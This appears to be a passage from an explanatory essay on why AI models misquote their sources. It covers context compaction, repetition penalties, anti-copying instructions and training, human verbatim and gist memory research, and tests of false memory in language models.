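| Software converts the page to plain text | The same sentence, perhaps with different apostrophes | Same words |
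| A small model answers a question about the page | He isn't angry and invites the agent's owner to write anonymously. | **Lost here** |
| Compaction shortens the conversation | Shambaugh: not angry, open to anonymous messages | Gist only |
| The agent writes the quotation | "I'm not angry, and you can write to me anonymously." | Altered quotation |

After the third step, the agent could copy its notes exactly and still misquote the source, because the notes contain "angry" instead of "upset". By Benj Edwards's account, the Ars Technica error happened in much the same way, except that he carried the paraphrase from step to step himself.

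The agent could still quote the sentence correctly by reopening the page, but it might not do so. *CliffCompaction* (2026) suggests that when a summary gets most things right, the model treats the summary as complete and doesn't go back to the source. A good summary may therefore be more likely to cause misquotation than one with obvious gaps.

In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 up to 7,000 facts about drugs, and it answered every question about them exactly. They then had it compress 2,000 facts from about 111,000 characters into a summary of 3,000 characters. Working from the summary, it answered 40 percent of the questions correctly. For the other 60 percent, it replied that it didn't have the information, and it made nothing up.

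In their other test, the model didn't detect the loss. The researchers placed 20 unusual project rules in a long conversation, such as a limit of 7 retries where the default is 3. After one round of compaction, 91 percent of the rules survived, and after three, 46 percent did. The model continued confidently and broke the rules it had lost. A likely reason for the difference is that each question in the drug test asked about a specific missing fact, while nothing in the later conversation referred to the missing rules.

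An (2026), in *Fidelity Before Structure*, measured the loss of exact detail more directly, by planting facts in 50-turn conversations and asking about them afterwards. With a memory made of summaries, 14 percent of answers were exact, against 91 percent with a memory that stored the original wording. In one of An's examples, the instruction "Please use type hints everywhere" is summarised as "the user prefers type hints", which loses the word "everywhere". But even under looser word matching the summaries scored only 19 percent, so most of the failures involved more than a changed word or two. Another system, which stored short extracts with a verbatim quotation attached to each, scored 93 percent, so summarising does little harm if the exact words are kept with the summary.

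*Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) compared several ways of storing a user's messages and found that the unedited text scored best. Even removing only filler and redundant words weakened exact matching.

The model that writes the answer also needs to receive the original wording. *REMORA* (2026) describes a memory assistant that stores each remark word for word beside a summary. The model reads the summary, and the software shows the original to users who ask what a memory is based on. A user could catch a misquotation this way, but the model would still quote from a summary.

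None of these tests asked for a direct quotation, but that matters less than it might, because a model can't copy words that aren't in its context, and its weights seldom contain them.

Sometimes the text given to the model already contains errors. Software that converts scanned pages to text can mistake "rn" for "m", and speech recognition can get a name wrong. A model that copies such a text perfectly will still misquote the source. If the source is a translation, the model can at best reproduce the translator's words.

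### Penalties for repeated words

Even when the source is in the context, the software's settings can change which word the model writes. Suppose the source's word has a logit of 10 and a synonym has 9, with no other word close. Temperature affects how often the model picks the synonym, but it never makes the synonym more likely than the source's word.

A repetition penalty can. Developers use it to stop models from getting stuck in loops. In its most common form, the software changes the logit z of every token that has already appeared:

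z′ = z / θ if z is zero or more

z′ = z × θ if z is negative

Here θ is the strength of the penalty, typically 1.1 to 1.3 according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). If the source's word has appeared before and the synonym hasn't, only the source's word loses points:

| Penalty | Source's word | Synonym | Choice at temperature 0 | Probability of source's word at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
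| None | 10 | 9 | Source's word | 73% |
| 1.1 | 9.1 | 9 | Source's word | 52% |
| 1.2 | 8.3 | 9 | Synonym | 34% |
| 1.3 | 7.7 | 9 | Synonym | 21% |

*Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties* (Hollows, 2026) gives the exact condition for such a reversal at temperature zero. The model picks an unpenalised runner-up if its score is less than z(1 − 1/θ) below the top token's original score, z, where θ is the penalty. In the example with a penalty of 1.2, the limit is 1.7 and the gap is 1, so the model picks the synonym. The formula predicted almost perfectly which tokens changed at nearly 49,000 positions in computer code.

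The repetition penalty's effect on quotation depends on which tokens count as having appeared. In the widely used Hugging Face library, these include the prompt by default, according to the source code that wassname (2026) copied in *hf transformers repetition penalty*. Pasting a source into the prompt therefore penalizes the words that a quotation needs. A synonym escapes the penalty only if it appears nowhere in the prompt or the answer. The presence penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount from a token's score, interferes less with quotation. In vLLM's *sampling params*, it counts only the text generated so far, so it penalizes a quoted word only if the answer has already used it.

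The same penalty can also have different effects on different models. Adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes the penalty's effect. If the two words had logits of 0 and −1, the source's word would still have a probability of 73 percent, and a penalty of 1.2 would leave its logit at 0, above the other word's. If the logits were 20 and 19, the same penalty would lower the source's word to 16.7, well below the other word.

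Hollows tested structured data, not quotation. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote valid JSON that followed the required format 97 percent of the time without a repetition penalty, 95.5 percent with a penalty of 1.1 and 23 percent with a penalty of 1.3. JSON has to repeat its punctuation much as a quotation has to repeat the source's words, so a strong penalty would probably damage quotations too. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, applies a penalty of 1.1 by default. At that strength, most of the damage would be to words where the model already rated an alternative almost as likely.

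A method called DRY penalises repeated runs of tokens instead of single ones. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) defines it this way:

z′ = z − λβⁿ⁻ᴸ if n is at least L

Here n is the length of the earlier run that the next token would continue, L is the length at which the penalty starts, and λ and β set its strength. If L is 4, λ is 1 and β is 1.5 (invented values), the penalty subtracts about 11 from the logit of a token that continues a run of 10, so a logit of 10 falls below zero. A verbatim quotation is one long matching run, so the penalty grows with every word the model copies correctly. Developers can make quotation marks interrupt the matching, but this only restarts the count at the opening mark.

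### Instructions and filters against copying

Companies also tell their models not to reproduce text, largely because of copyright. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (Shilkov, 2025) examines the instructions that Claude Code sent to the small model that read web pages for it. The instructions set "a strict 125-character maximum for quotes from any source document", allowed quotation marks only around exact wording, and required the model to word everything else differently from the page.

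Following these rules should make a model's quotations shorter without making them false. Shambaugh's sentence has 63 characters and would fit, but many useful quotations wouldn't, since those in the medical guideline test averaged roughly 150 to 210 characters for the models listed earlier. When a passage is too long, the model has to cut or paraphrase it, and it will misquote if it condenses the wording but keeps the quotation marks.

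Because the rest of the answer must be reworded, another model that later puts quotation marks around a sentence from it will misquote the page. An AI tool made a similar error when it turned a summary of Pierre Poilievre's views into a quotation in the New York Times.

Anthropic's published instructions for its consumer apps are stricter. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, found a new rule that Claude Fable 5.1 "does not reproduce song lyrics, poems, or passages from books and articles". The rule also covers parts of a work, but exempts lyrics and poems first published before 1929. Claude is supposed to decline and offer to describe or analyse the work instead. This avoids false quotation, but a user who wanted the exact words gets a paraphrase. Anthropic doesn't publish its separate instructions on web search and citation, so outsiders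 can't easily tell whether the apps also have a length limit.

Nobody appears to have tested whether a limit on quotation length makes models reword text inside quotation marks. A simple experiment would be to give a model the same articles with and without the limit, ask it for quotations, and compare each quotation with its article.

The closest test measures recall from training. In *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) asked Tulu 3, a model with 8 billion weights, for poems and the openings of books in the public domain. They counted a quotation as recalled if the longest sequence of words it shared with the original, in order but with gaps allowed, was more than half the length of the passage. Tulu recalled 28 percent of the passages normally and 17.3 percent when a standing instruction discouraged copying. The same instruction reduced unwanted copying of web text only from 19.9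 to 16 percent, so it reduced the quotations users had asked for more than the copying it was meant to prevent. The scores don't show whether the model refused, paraphrased openly or wrote a false quotation.

A filter on the model's output can cause rewording more directly. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Daphne Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter that blocks any token that would complete a long run of text from the training data. The model then takes another token and continues, so it can still produce a close copy with a few words changed. The researchers treated this as a failure to protect private data, but the filter would also alter an exact quotation whenever the passage was in the training data. A filter that withheld the whole answer would not reword the quotation.

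### Training towards paraphrase

Training can make a model prefer rewording to quoting. Chen and colleagues collected 16,000 passages that a model had largely memorised and used another model to paraphrase each one. They then used direct preference optimization, the method behind Quote-Tuning, to make the paraphrase more likely than the original. Tulu's quotation recall fell from 28 to 5.5 percent. In another version, they trained the model to follow a label that allowed or forbade copying. Its recall was 27.5 percent when copying was allowed and 10.5 percent when it was forbidden. Training can therefore discourage copying without destroying the ability to quote on request.

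Ordinary assistant training might have a similar effect by accident. If the people who rate answers prefer a smooth summary to a string of quotations, the model will learn to write summaries. The figures from Chen and colleagues give some evidence against a large effect. In Tulu 3, an assistant built from Llama 3.1 8B, the extra training cut unrequested copying of web text from 33.4 to 19.9 percent, but recall of quotations on request hardly changed (26.5 to 28 percent). This is a single small model quoting from memory, though, and the result may not carry over to quoting text in the context.

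*Copy Less, Ground More* (Fang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that heavy copying from the prompt went with wrong answers in models that reason before they answer, which also gives developers a reason to discourage copying. The study gave seven such models long arithmetic problems and measured the share of three-token runs in their reasoning that also occurred in the prompt. With prompts of 8,000 tokens, the share ranged from 20 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 44 percent for Qwen3.5-9B. At 64,000 tokens, it was 30 percent for Claude and 71 percent for Qwen-3.5-Plus. In an example from another task, a model that had to find the three most common words in a long text copied the text until it ran out of space and never answered.

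Fang and colleagues trained models with a reward that distinguishes useful copying from useless copying:

reward = accuracy + 0.1 × overlap with relevant text − 0.3 × overlap with irrelevant text

On LongBench-v2, a test of understanding long documents, a Qwen model trained with this reward had an overlap of 22.6 percent, compared with 27.2 percent for the same model trained on accuracy alone.

Fang and colleagues did not measure quotation. Three-token runs are little guide to whether a 40-word passage is exact, and the measurements cover the model's reasoning, which may differ from what it quotes in its answer. The reward also favours copying relevant text, which would presumably include any passage the user wanted quoted. A penalty without that bonus for relevant text could do more harm, but developers have a reason to avoid it, because it lowered a smaller model's average score to 72 percent,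 below the 78.5 percent the model reached when trained on accuracy alone.

### Which causes have the best evidence?

Loss of the source text ranks first among these causes of paraphrase, because companies document it in their own products, several experiments have measured it, and skill at copying cannot make up for it. Repetition penalties rank second because the arithmetic is certain and Hollows measured serious damage to a related task, but they matter only where the software applies them. Instructions and training against copying rank third. Both reduced the recall of quotations, but the evidence comes from small models quoting from memory.

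Length limits and token-by-token filters could plausibly cause altered quotations, but the decisive experiment is missing, at least for length limits. An accidental preference for fluent summaries is the least supported explanation, since the one relevant comparison showed no loss of quotation recall.

This order reflects the evidence for each cause, not how often it operates, which nobody has measured. For a particular misquotation, the first thing to check is whether the source's exact words were in the model's context when it wrote the quotation. Chat products rarely show users that context, but a developer can record it.

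## How do people remember wording and meaning?

People usually forget the wording of a sentence long before they forget its meaning. Psychologists have had good evidence of this since the 1960s. They still disagree about whether wording and meaning leave separate traces in memory, and about how much wording people retain without noticing.

### How quickly wording fades

In 1967, Jacqueline Sachs played 24 recorded passages to 96 people. After each passage, they heard a test sentence and judged whether it was identical to one in the passage or slightly different. The original sentence had come immediately before the test, or 80 or 160 syllables earlier. Eighty syllables is about 50 words, or 20 to 30 seconds of speech.

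The table shows the kinds of change Sachs used. Its first two sentences come from this line of research and are quoted in *Asymmetry in the retention of content and surface linguistic information during reading* (Bordag, Opitz and Berulava, 2025). The other two are invented variations.

| Test sentence | Change | Noticed at once? | Noticed after 80 syllables or more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wealthy manufacturer, Matthew Bolton, sought out the young inventor. | None (the original) | – | – |
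| A wealthy manufacturer, Matthew Bolton, sought the young inventor out. | Form only | Usually | Little better than chance |
| The young inventor was sought out by a wealthy manufacturer, Matthew Bolton. | Active to passive | Usually | Little better than chance |
| The young inventor sought out a wealthy manufacturer, Matthew Bolton. | Meaning | Usually | Usually |

The reversed sentence contains the same words as the original, while the passive one adds "was" and "by". Listeners who miss the passive but notice the reversal must be comparing meanings. Sachs concluded that people remember a sentence's wording only until they have understood it, and that their memory of the meaning doesn't depend on the wording afterwards.

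Robert Jarvella found in 1971 that sentence boundaries matter as well as time. He interrupted recorded passages and asked listeners to write down the last part word for word. These invented endings follow his design:

- The villagers left the valley after the harvest had failed. Their landlord moved to the city.
- The villagers had very little money. After the harvest had failed, their landlord moved to the city.

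The clause about the harvest has the same words in both, and the same number of words follow it. Yet listeners recalled such a clause verbatim far more often when it was part of the final sentence, as in the second ending. This fits Sachs's explanation, since a listener may need to remember the earlier words until the sentence ends.

The same year, John Bransford and Jeffery Franks showed that people can be confident that they have heard a sentence when they have not. One of their scenes consisted of four simple ideas: the ants were in the kitchen, the jelly was on the table, the jelly was sweet, and the ants ate the jelly. Participants heard sentences that expressed one, two or three of these ideas, but never all four. In the recognition test, they were most confident that they had heard the sentence expressing all four. They could hardly tell old sentences from new ones about the same scene,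 though they rejected sentences that mixed ideas from different scenes.

Participants had apparently combined the ideas into a whole and compared each test sentence with it. But the design also made the wording unusually hard to remember, because so many sentences reused the same few ideas.

### Two traces of one sentence

Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna developed fuzzy-trace theory in the 1990s to explain findings like these. In their view, a person who reads a sentence simultaneously stores a verbatim trace of its surface details and a gist trace of its meaning, and does not need the verbatim trace to work out the gist. In *Fuzzy-Trace Theory and False Memory*, Brainerd and Reyna (2002) use this distinction to explain false memories in both the laboratory and everyday life.

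People can also retrieve the two traces separately, with different cues. Suppose someone studies a list of dog breeds that includes "poodle" but not "spaniel". Seeing "poodle" again is a good cue for the verbatim trace of that word. Seeing "spaniel" is a better cue for the gist, that the list was about dogs, while an unrelated word such as "chair" is a poor cue for either trace.

False recognition happens when a new item matches the gist and the person can't retrieve the verbatim trace. A word such as "spaniel" then seems familiar, and the person accepts it. A person who does retrieve the verbatim trace can use it to reject the new item, which psychologists call recollection rejection. For example, someone who remembers that Scott Shambaugh wrote "I'm not upset" can reject "I'm not angry", even though the meaning fits.

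The two traces therefore both help people recognize an old item, but they have opposing effects when an item is new but similar. Since verbatim traces fade faster, the theory predicts that correct recognition falls over time while false recognition rises. Brainerd, Reyna and a colleague found this pattern. The theory also explains why studying a list more often can first increase false memories and then reduce them. A few repetitions strengthen the gist, and further ones make the verbatim traces strong enough for people to reject similar items.

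### How conjoint recognition separates the two

A person who correctly recognises a word may remember the word itself, remember only its meaning, or be guessing. The answer alone doesn't show which. *Conjoint Recognition* (Brainerd, Reyna and Mojardin, 1999) introduced a method for estimating how often each happens.

Participants study a list and then see three kinds of words: studied words, new words related to a studied word, and unrelated new words. In the original version, one group accepts only studied words, another accepts only related words, and a third accepts both. *A Simplified Conjoint Recognition Paradigm for the Measurement of Gist and Verbatim Memory* (Stahl and Klauer, 2008) describes a version that needs only one group, in which each participant labels every word "studied", "related" or "new". Their material included pairs of job names with the same meaning, such as "barber"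 and "hairdresser", so a participant who studied one could later see the other.

Suppose participants see 100 words of each kind and give these (invented) answers:

| Word shown | "Studied" | "Related" | "New" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studied, such as "barber" | 58 | 18 | 24 |
| Related, such as "hairdresser" | 24 | 44 | 32 |
| Unrelated, such as "pilot" | 10 | 10 | 80 |

The unrelated words show how people guess, because there is nothing about them to remember. Participants call 20 percent of them old in some way, and split those answers equally between "studied" and "related". The other estimates follow in steps:

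1. Participants called 18 studied words "related", so they must have remembered the meaning without the wording, or guessed. As they choose equally between the two labels in that state, another 18 of their "studied" answers came about the same way.
2. That leaves 58 − 18 = 40 words that they recognised from a verbatim trace, or 40 percent.
3. They called 24 studied words "new". People with no trace of a word say "new" 80 percent of the time, so they had no trace of 24 / 0.8 = 30 words.
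4. The remaining 30 of the 60 words without a verbatim trace left a gist trace, so the estimate for gist is 50 percent.

The same steps work for the related words. Participants correctly labelled 44 out of 100 "related", and about 24 of those answers came from gist or guessing. The other 20 or so came from recollection rejection, in which the new word reminded participants of the original and they could tell the two apart.

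In symbols, the probability of answering "studied" to a studied word is

P = V + (1 − V)Ga + (1 − V)(1 − G)ba

V is the probability of retrieving the verbatim trace, and G is the probability of retrieving the gist when the verbatim trace is unavailable. b is the probability of guessing that the meaning is old when neither is available, and a is the probability of then choosing "studied" over "related". The example's values (V = 0.4, G = 0.5, b = 0.2 and a = 0.5) give 0.58, which matches the table.

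These estimates are useful only if V measures memory for wording and G measures memory for meaning. Stahl and Klauer tested this in six experiments. Studying four words on the same theme instead of one raised the gist estimates, while studying the same word repeatedly raised the verbatim estimate. A priming procedure raised the estimate for recollection rejection, but that estimate was often small, and in one experiment it was zero, so people may not often use the wording they remember to reject similar words.

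### Lists that produce a missing word

The best-known experiments on false memory use lists of related words. A typical list has "bed", "rest", "awake", "tired" and "dream", but not "sleep". In 1959, James Deese read 12-word lists like this to 50 students and asked them to recall each list immediately. They recalled the missing word up to 44 percent of the time, depending on the list.

Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott revived the method in 1995. Using six of Deese's most effective lists, they found that students recalled the missing word 40 percent of the time. In a second experiment with 15-word lists, the rate rose to 55 percent.

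Roediger and McDermott also asked participants whether they remembered the moment of hearing each word or just knew that it had been on the list. In 72 percent of the cases where participants falsely recognised a missing word from a list they had already tried to recall, they said they remembered hearing it. Roediger and McDermott had expected mostly "know" answers for the missing words.

Vivid false memories like these are hard for fuzzy-trace theory to explain, because a gist trace is supposed to lack the details of an experience. Brainerd and Reyna argue that a very close match to the gist can produce a false feeling of recollection, called phantom recollection. In *Conjoint recognition and phantom recollection*, Brainerd and colleagues (2001) developed a way to measure it from recognition answers instead of people's reports of how remembering feels. Stahl and Klauer added phantom recollection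 to their model for one experiment with such lists and estimated that it occurred 11 and 15 percent of the time, but neither estimate differed significantly from zero.

### How people rebuild a sentence

Even when people recall a sentence a few seconds after reading it, they may be rebuilding it instead of repeating stored words. Mary Potter and Linda Lombardi proposed this in 1990, based on an experiment in which participants read a sentence, then a short list of unconnected words, and then had to recall the sentence. One sentence was about a knight riding around a palace. When the researchers included "castle" in the list, participants often recalled "castle" instead of "palace".

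Potter and Lombardi propose that people remember the meaning of a sentence and put it into words again, much as they would express a thought of their own. They tend to choose words they have read recently, because those are easier to retrieve. These are usually the sentence's own words, so people recall it correctly. A planted synonym is just as recent and fits the meaning, so it can replace the original word.

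If this is correct, word-perfect recall doesn't prove that someone has a verbatim trace. The person may have rebuilt the sentence from its meaning and happened to choose the same words.

Choosing the same words doesn't explain why people also tend to keep the same grammar, since a speaker could say either "She rented him an apartment" or "She rented an apartment to him". Potter and Lombardi (1998), in *Syntactic Priming in Immediate Recall of Sentences*, attribute the repeated grammar to priming, in which a person who has just processed a grammatical pattern is more likely to use it again. In an earlier study, they had planted verbs that didn't fit the original pattern. For example, a sentence with "gave the museum a painting" might be followed by "donated". English speakers don't usually say "donated the museum a painting", and participants who used such a verb tended to change the rest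 of the sentence to suit it. This is hard to explain if they were recalling a stored string and replacing one word.

Other researchers objected that the list might have erased the memory of how the sentence sounded. When participants recalled the sentence without a list in between, its sound did affect how often planted words intruded. Patients with poor short-term memory for sounds also have more trouble repeating sentences than understanding them. So people probably use both sound and meaning when they repeat a sentence immediately, and have to rely more on meaning after an interruption.

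### Wording people don't know they remember

Later experiments found that people remember some exact wording for longer than half a minute, though Sachs's results might suggest that almost all of it is gone by then. Gurevich, Johnson and Goldberg (2010), in *Incidental verbatim memory for language*, had people listen to 300-word stories without telling them that a memory test would follow. The listeners recognised and recalled full sentences better than chance, even when the researchers controlled for memory of the meaning. Six days later, when participants described the scenes from a story, they reproduced some of the sentences they had heard, though nobody had asked them to recall anything.

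In *False Memory of Grammatical Constructions*, Fergus and Goldberg (2026) tested 148 adults on sentences and close paraphrases, such as "Kids find ice skating really fun" and "Ice skating is really fun for kids". They measured performance with d′, which compares how often people accept old sentences with how often they wrongly accept new ones, and is 0 when people can't tell them apart. The average was 0.21, reliably above zero but very small. With that score, someone with no bias towards "yes" or "no" would be right about 54 percent of the time.

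Fergus and Goldberg argue that people must remember something of a phrase's wording after hearing it once. Otherwise, the thousandth hearing would be no different from the first, and nobody would learn idioms. They read the older experiments as evidence that people remember meaning better than wording, not that they don't remember wording at all.

The same research found false memory for grammar. In one experiment, participants read 12 sentences with the same pattern, such as "She rented him an apartment". They then falsely recognised new sentences with that pattern more often than paraphrases with a different one. In a second experiment, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant. In both experiments, false recognition was more common when the new sentence used the pattern's most typical word, which for this pattern is "give".

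Readers can even remember some of the wording of a book chapter. In *Long-Lasting Verbatim Memory for the Words of Books After a Single Reading*, Kuhbandner (2020) asked 41 students to read 32 pages of a book about the brain and judge how well it taught its subject. He then showed them two versions of each page, which differed in one unimportant word. For example, one version of the German text might have "gegenwärtiges" and the other "momentanes", both meaning "current". He asked the students to choose the version they had read, and to follow their intuition if they weren't sure.

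Because guessing gives the right answer half the time, Kuhbandner corrected the scores:

words remembered (%) = 2 × correct answers (%) − 100

By this measure, students remembered 20.9 percent of the words immediately and 7.3 percent a week later. In other words, they chose correctly about 60 percent of the time at first and 54 percent after a week. The evidence for the later result is fairly weak because its confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 13.8 percent. Students also did better than chance on the immediate test when they believed they were guessing.

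These results challenge Sachs's conclusion that people keep the form of a sentence only until they have understood it. They are less of a problem for fuzzy-trace theory, which says that people store verbatim traces but lose access to them faster than to gist. The results don't mean that people could write out what they had read. Choosing between two words is much easier than producing the right one, and even then the students were wrong about 40 percent of the time.

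People also remember more of the wording if they expect a test, if the words are emotionally charged, or if they say them aloud. Whether the text is in their native language matters too. Bordag and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 64 native and 64 non-native readers of German. Non-native readers were more likely to slow down when a sentence reappeared in a different grammatical form, which suggests that they remembered the original form better. Native readers were better at noticing changes in content. Fluent readers may therefore forget wording partly because they understand it so easily.

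### Can other theories explain false memory without gist?

Some theories explain false memories without a separate gist trace. Ball, Robison and colleagues (2021) contrast one of them, activation-monitoring theory, with fuzzy-trace theory in *Individual Differences in Disqualifying Monitoring Underlie False Recognition of Associative and Conjunction Lures*. In activation-monitoring theory, words are linked in memory by association, so hearing a list that includes "bed" and "tired" automatically activates "sleep". The person may later fail to work out that "sleep" came to mind on its own and was not on the list. This is a source-monitoring error, in which someone remembers an idea but is wrong about where it came from.

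One of Deese's observations supports the associative part of this account. He reported that a list containing "short" could make people recall "man", but a list containing "man" did not make them recall "short". Similarity in meaning alone has trouble explaining this difference, because it is the same in both directions, while an association can be stronger in one direction. Warnings reduced false memories if people received them before hearing the lists, but not if they received them just before recall, which suggests that much of the error begins while people are listening.

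Fuzzy-trace theorists reply that strongly associated words usually share a meaning, so experiments that vary the associations tend to vary the gist too. They also point out that false memories can last longer than true ones. Gist traces are supposed to last, while a brief burst of activation should fade quickly. But activation-monitoring theory could also explain this, because someone who thinks of "sleep" during the list may form a lasting memory of that thought. Younger children make fewer of these errors than older children and adults, which either theory could explain, since younger children may be worse at extracting gist or may have weaker associations between words.

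Douglas Hintzman's model MINERVA 2, from the 1980s, does without both gist traces and spreading activation. It stores each experience as a separate trace, a list of features. When a test item appears, the model compares it with every trace at once and adds up the results:

familiarity = Σ S³

S is the similarity between the test item and one trace, with a maximum of 1. Cubing S makes close matches count far more than distant ones.

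Suppose a person studies five words, each with ten features that can be either +1 or −1. Each studied word differs in two features from a theme word that was not studied, and no two studied words differ from it in the same features. The similarity of two words is the number of matching features minus the number of mismatches, divided by ten.

| Test word | Similarity to the five traces | Familiarity |
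|---|---|---|
| A studied word | 1 to its own trace, 0.2 to the other four | 1 + 4 × 0.008 = 1.03 |
| The missing theme word | 0.6 to all five | 5 × 0.216 = 1.08 |

The missing word is slightly more familiar than a word the person studied, even though the model contains only accurate traces of the five studied words. So false recognition alone is not evidence for gist traces. In *Sentence Memory*, Kintsch, Welsch and colleagues (1990) explained sentence recognition by combining theories developed for word lists with the idea that readers represent a text at several levels, including its wording and its meaning.

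Fuzzy-trace theorists reply that MINERVA 2's single measure of familiarity can't easily explain why some conditions change true and false memory in opposite directions. If a delay weakens all the traces, studied and new items should both become less familiar, yet false recognition can rise as correct recognition falls. A defender of MINERVA 2 could argue that people become more willing to say "yes" after a delay. A defender could also add a process by which people recall the original and reject the new item, but that would bring the model closer to fuzzy-trace theory.

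Conjoint recognition can't settle the dispute by itself. Stahl and Klauer proved that their model is mathematically equivalent to a source-monitoring model, so both fit the same answers equally well. The source-monitoring model estimates how often people remember an item at all and how often they then remember its source. In the earlier example, a verbatim estimate of 40 percent and a gist estimate of 50 percent become a 70 percent chance of remembering the item and a 57 percent chance of then remembering its source.

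The experiments give some reason to prefer the account based on verbatim and gist traces. Repeating a word raised only the verbatim estimate, as fuzzy-trace theory predicts. In the source-monitoring version, repetition raised source memory in both experiments, but it also raised memory for studied items in one and for related items in the other, which is harder to explain. But Stahl and Klauer designed these experiments to separate memory for wording from memory for meaning, and they note that the source-monitoring version may be easier to interpret in experiments designed to separate memory for items from memory for their sources.

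## Does human memory research explain the models' errors?

Human memory research describes many misquotations well, but it doesn't explain why a model misquotes a source that is in its context. The exact words remain available to the model there, whereas a person usually forgets them within a minute. Human memory is a better comparison when a model quotes from its training data.

The argument for a human explanation goes like this:

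1. A model carries information about a passage's wording and, separately, about its meaning.
2. When the model quotes, either kind of information can determine the next word.
3. The model misquotes when meaning determines a word that wording should have determined.
4. People misquote in the same way, according to fuzzy-trace theory, so the theory also explains the models' errors.

Similar errors in people and models don't establish a shared cause. In fuzzy-trace theory, people rely on meaning because they lose access to the exact wording first. If a model misquotes wording it can still access, the theory describes the error correctly but gives the wrong cause.

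### Do models carry wording and meaning separately?

The best evidence for the first premise comes from Feucht and colleagues, who found that models paraphrased a sentence when their token heads were disabled. But they compare their two copying routes with theories of reading, not with fuzzy-trace theory. The patient who read CANARY as "parrot" was looking at the word, so he hadn't forgotten it. A model quoting from its context also has the text available, so its errors are more like slips in reading or transcription than failures of memory.

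The same study suggests another possible cause of paraphrase. Some attention heads, called function vector heads, carry information about which task to do. The researchers took the output of these heads from a prompt that translated French into English and inserted it into one that translated German into Russian. The model then tended to translate the German word into English. A model could therefore have both the wording and the meaning of a passage but paraphrase it because something in the prompt signals that task. People also paraphrase to suit a task, as Wade and Clark found when they told participants to retell a dialogue entertainingly, but this kind of paraphrase isn't a failure of memory.

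Some evidence also supports the second premise. In the pronoun tests by Trinley and colleagues, the two copying routes competed in some undamaged models, but the token route caused the errors there.

### Does wording fade from the context?

*Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models* (Armeni, Honey and Linzen, 2022) tested how well models retain a list of words. The models were GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and an LSTM, an older type of network that compresses everything it has read into a fixed set of numbers. Each model read a short story in which Mary writes down a list of nouns, takes a break and reads the list again.

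The researchers measured how unexpected each noun was, using a quantity called surprisal:

surprisal(w) = −log₂ P(w | preceding text)

A noun with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. If a model retains the first list, the nouns should have a much lower surprisal the second time. These are GPT-2's results for lists of ten unrelated nouns:

| Second list | Surprisal, as a share of the first list's |
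|---|---|
| Same nouns, same order | 2% |
| Same nouns, different order | 58% |
| New nouns | 96% |

At 2 percent of its initial surprisal, a noun that began at 10 bits would fall to 0.2 bits, or a probability of about 87 percent. GPT-2 clearly assigned higher probability to the nouns in their original order, whereas a model that retained only the gist would predict the first two lists about equally well.

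Lengthening the text between the lists from 26 to 435 tokens hardly changed GPT-2's results. The longer text is roughly 330 words, more than six times the amount of speech after which Sachs's listeners could barely tell whether a sentence's form had changed.

The LSTM's memory was more like human memory for gist. When 26 tokens separated the lists, a repeated list was only about 5 percent less surprising to the LSTM, and only if its nouns belonged to one category, such as birds. The order of the nouns made no difference. So a language model can have a gist-like memory, but GPT-2, a transformer like most of today's chatbots, did not. When Armeni and colleagues scrambled GPT-2's attention, it recalled the words much less well and lost their order.

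### Do models remember words they never saw?

Two studies gave models the kind of word list that makes people remember "sleep" when they have only heard related words. de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, presented 12 lists to six open models and then asked about 168 words, using 30 versions of the prompt. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4.1 a total of 120 words from eight lists. The table shows how often each model said that a word had been on a list:

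| Model | Studied words | Missing theme words | Other new words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 11.4% | 5.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99.8% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 99.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.1% | 6.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.8% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 98.3% | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2 72B | 99.7% | 0% | 0% |

People accepted the missing words about 70 percent of the time in an experiment with the same lists that de Langis and colleagues used. Gemma 2 9B shows the clearest human-like effect, but the effect is much weaker than in people. Qwen2 7B accepted about a third of all new words, so the theme words did not mislead it in particular. The larger open models made almost no errors. Cao and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, which rejected every missing word.

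These comparisons aren't fair to people, because the lists remained in the models' context. A person who could look back at the lists would presumably do well too. Cao and colleagues had GPT-4.1 solve arithmetic problems before one of the tests, and *Memory GAPS* (2024) describes a "delayed" test in which the questions come later in the same chat. Delays like these give a person's memory time to fade, but they don't remove the list from the model's context. The two studies in the table also didn't use conjoint recognition, so they don't estimate memory for wording and memory for meaning separately.

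GPT-4.1 made many more errors in another test by Cao and colleagues. The model read a long list of facts about which object was in which location, then judged whether particular pairs had been on the list. The names were made up, so it couldn't rely on associations it already knew. When each object and location appeared in only one fact, GPT-4.1 accepted 17 percent of the false pairs. When each appeared in 20 facts, it accepted 53 percent of the false pairs, though it still recognised nearly 99 percent of the true ones.

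The model seems to have accepted false pairs because both names were familiar, whereas in ordinary forgetting people recognise fewer of the things they studied. A similar error could explain why ChatGPT attributed a genuine quotation about Ukraine's minerals deal to Volodymyr Zelensky instead of his economy minister, since both the speaker and the words may have been in its context. Cao and colleagues suggest that the best match among theories of human memory is one that adds up a test item's similarity to everything studied. Hintzman's MINERVA 2 works this way and has no gist traces.

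*Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with 50 people on ten memory tasks. People could repeat 6.88 digits on average, while every model could repeat 20. Telling the models to act like people with limited memory generally made little difference.

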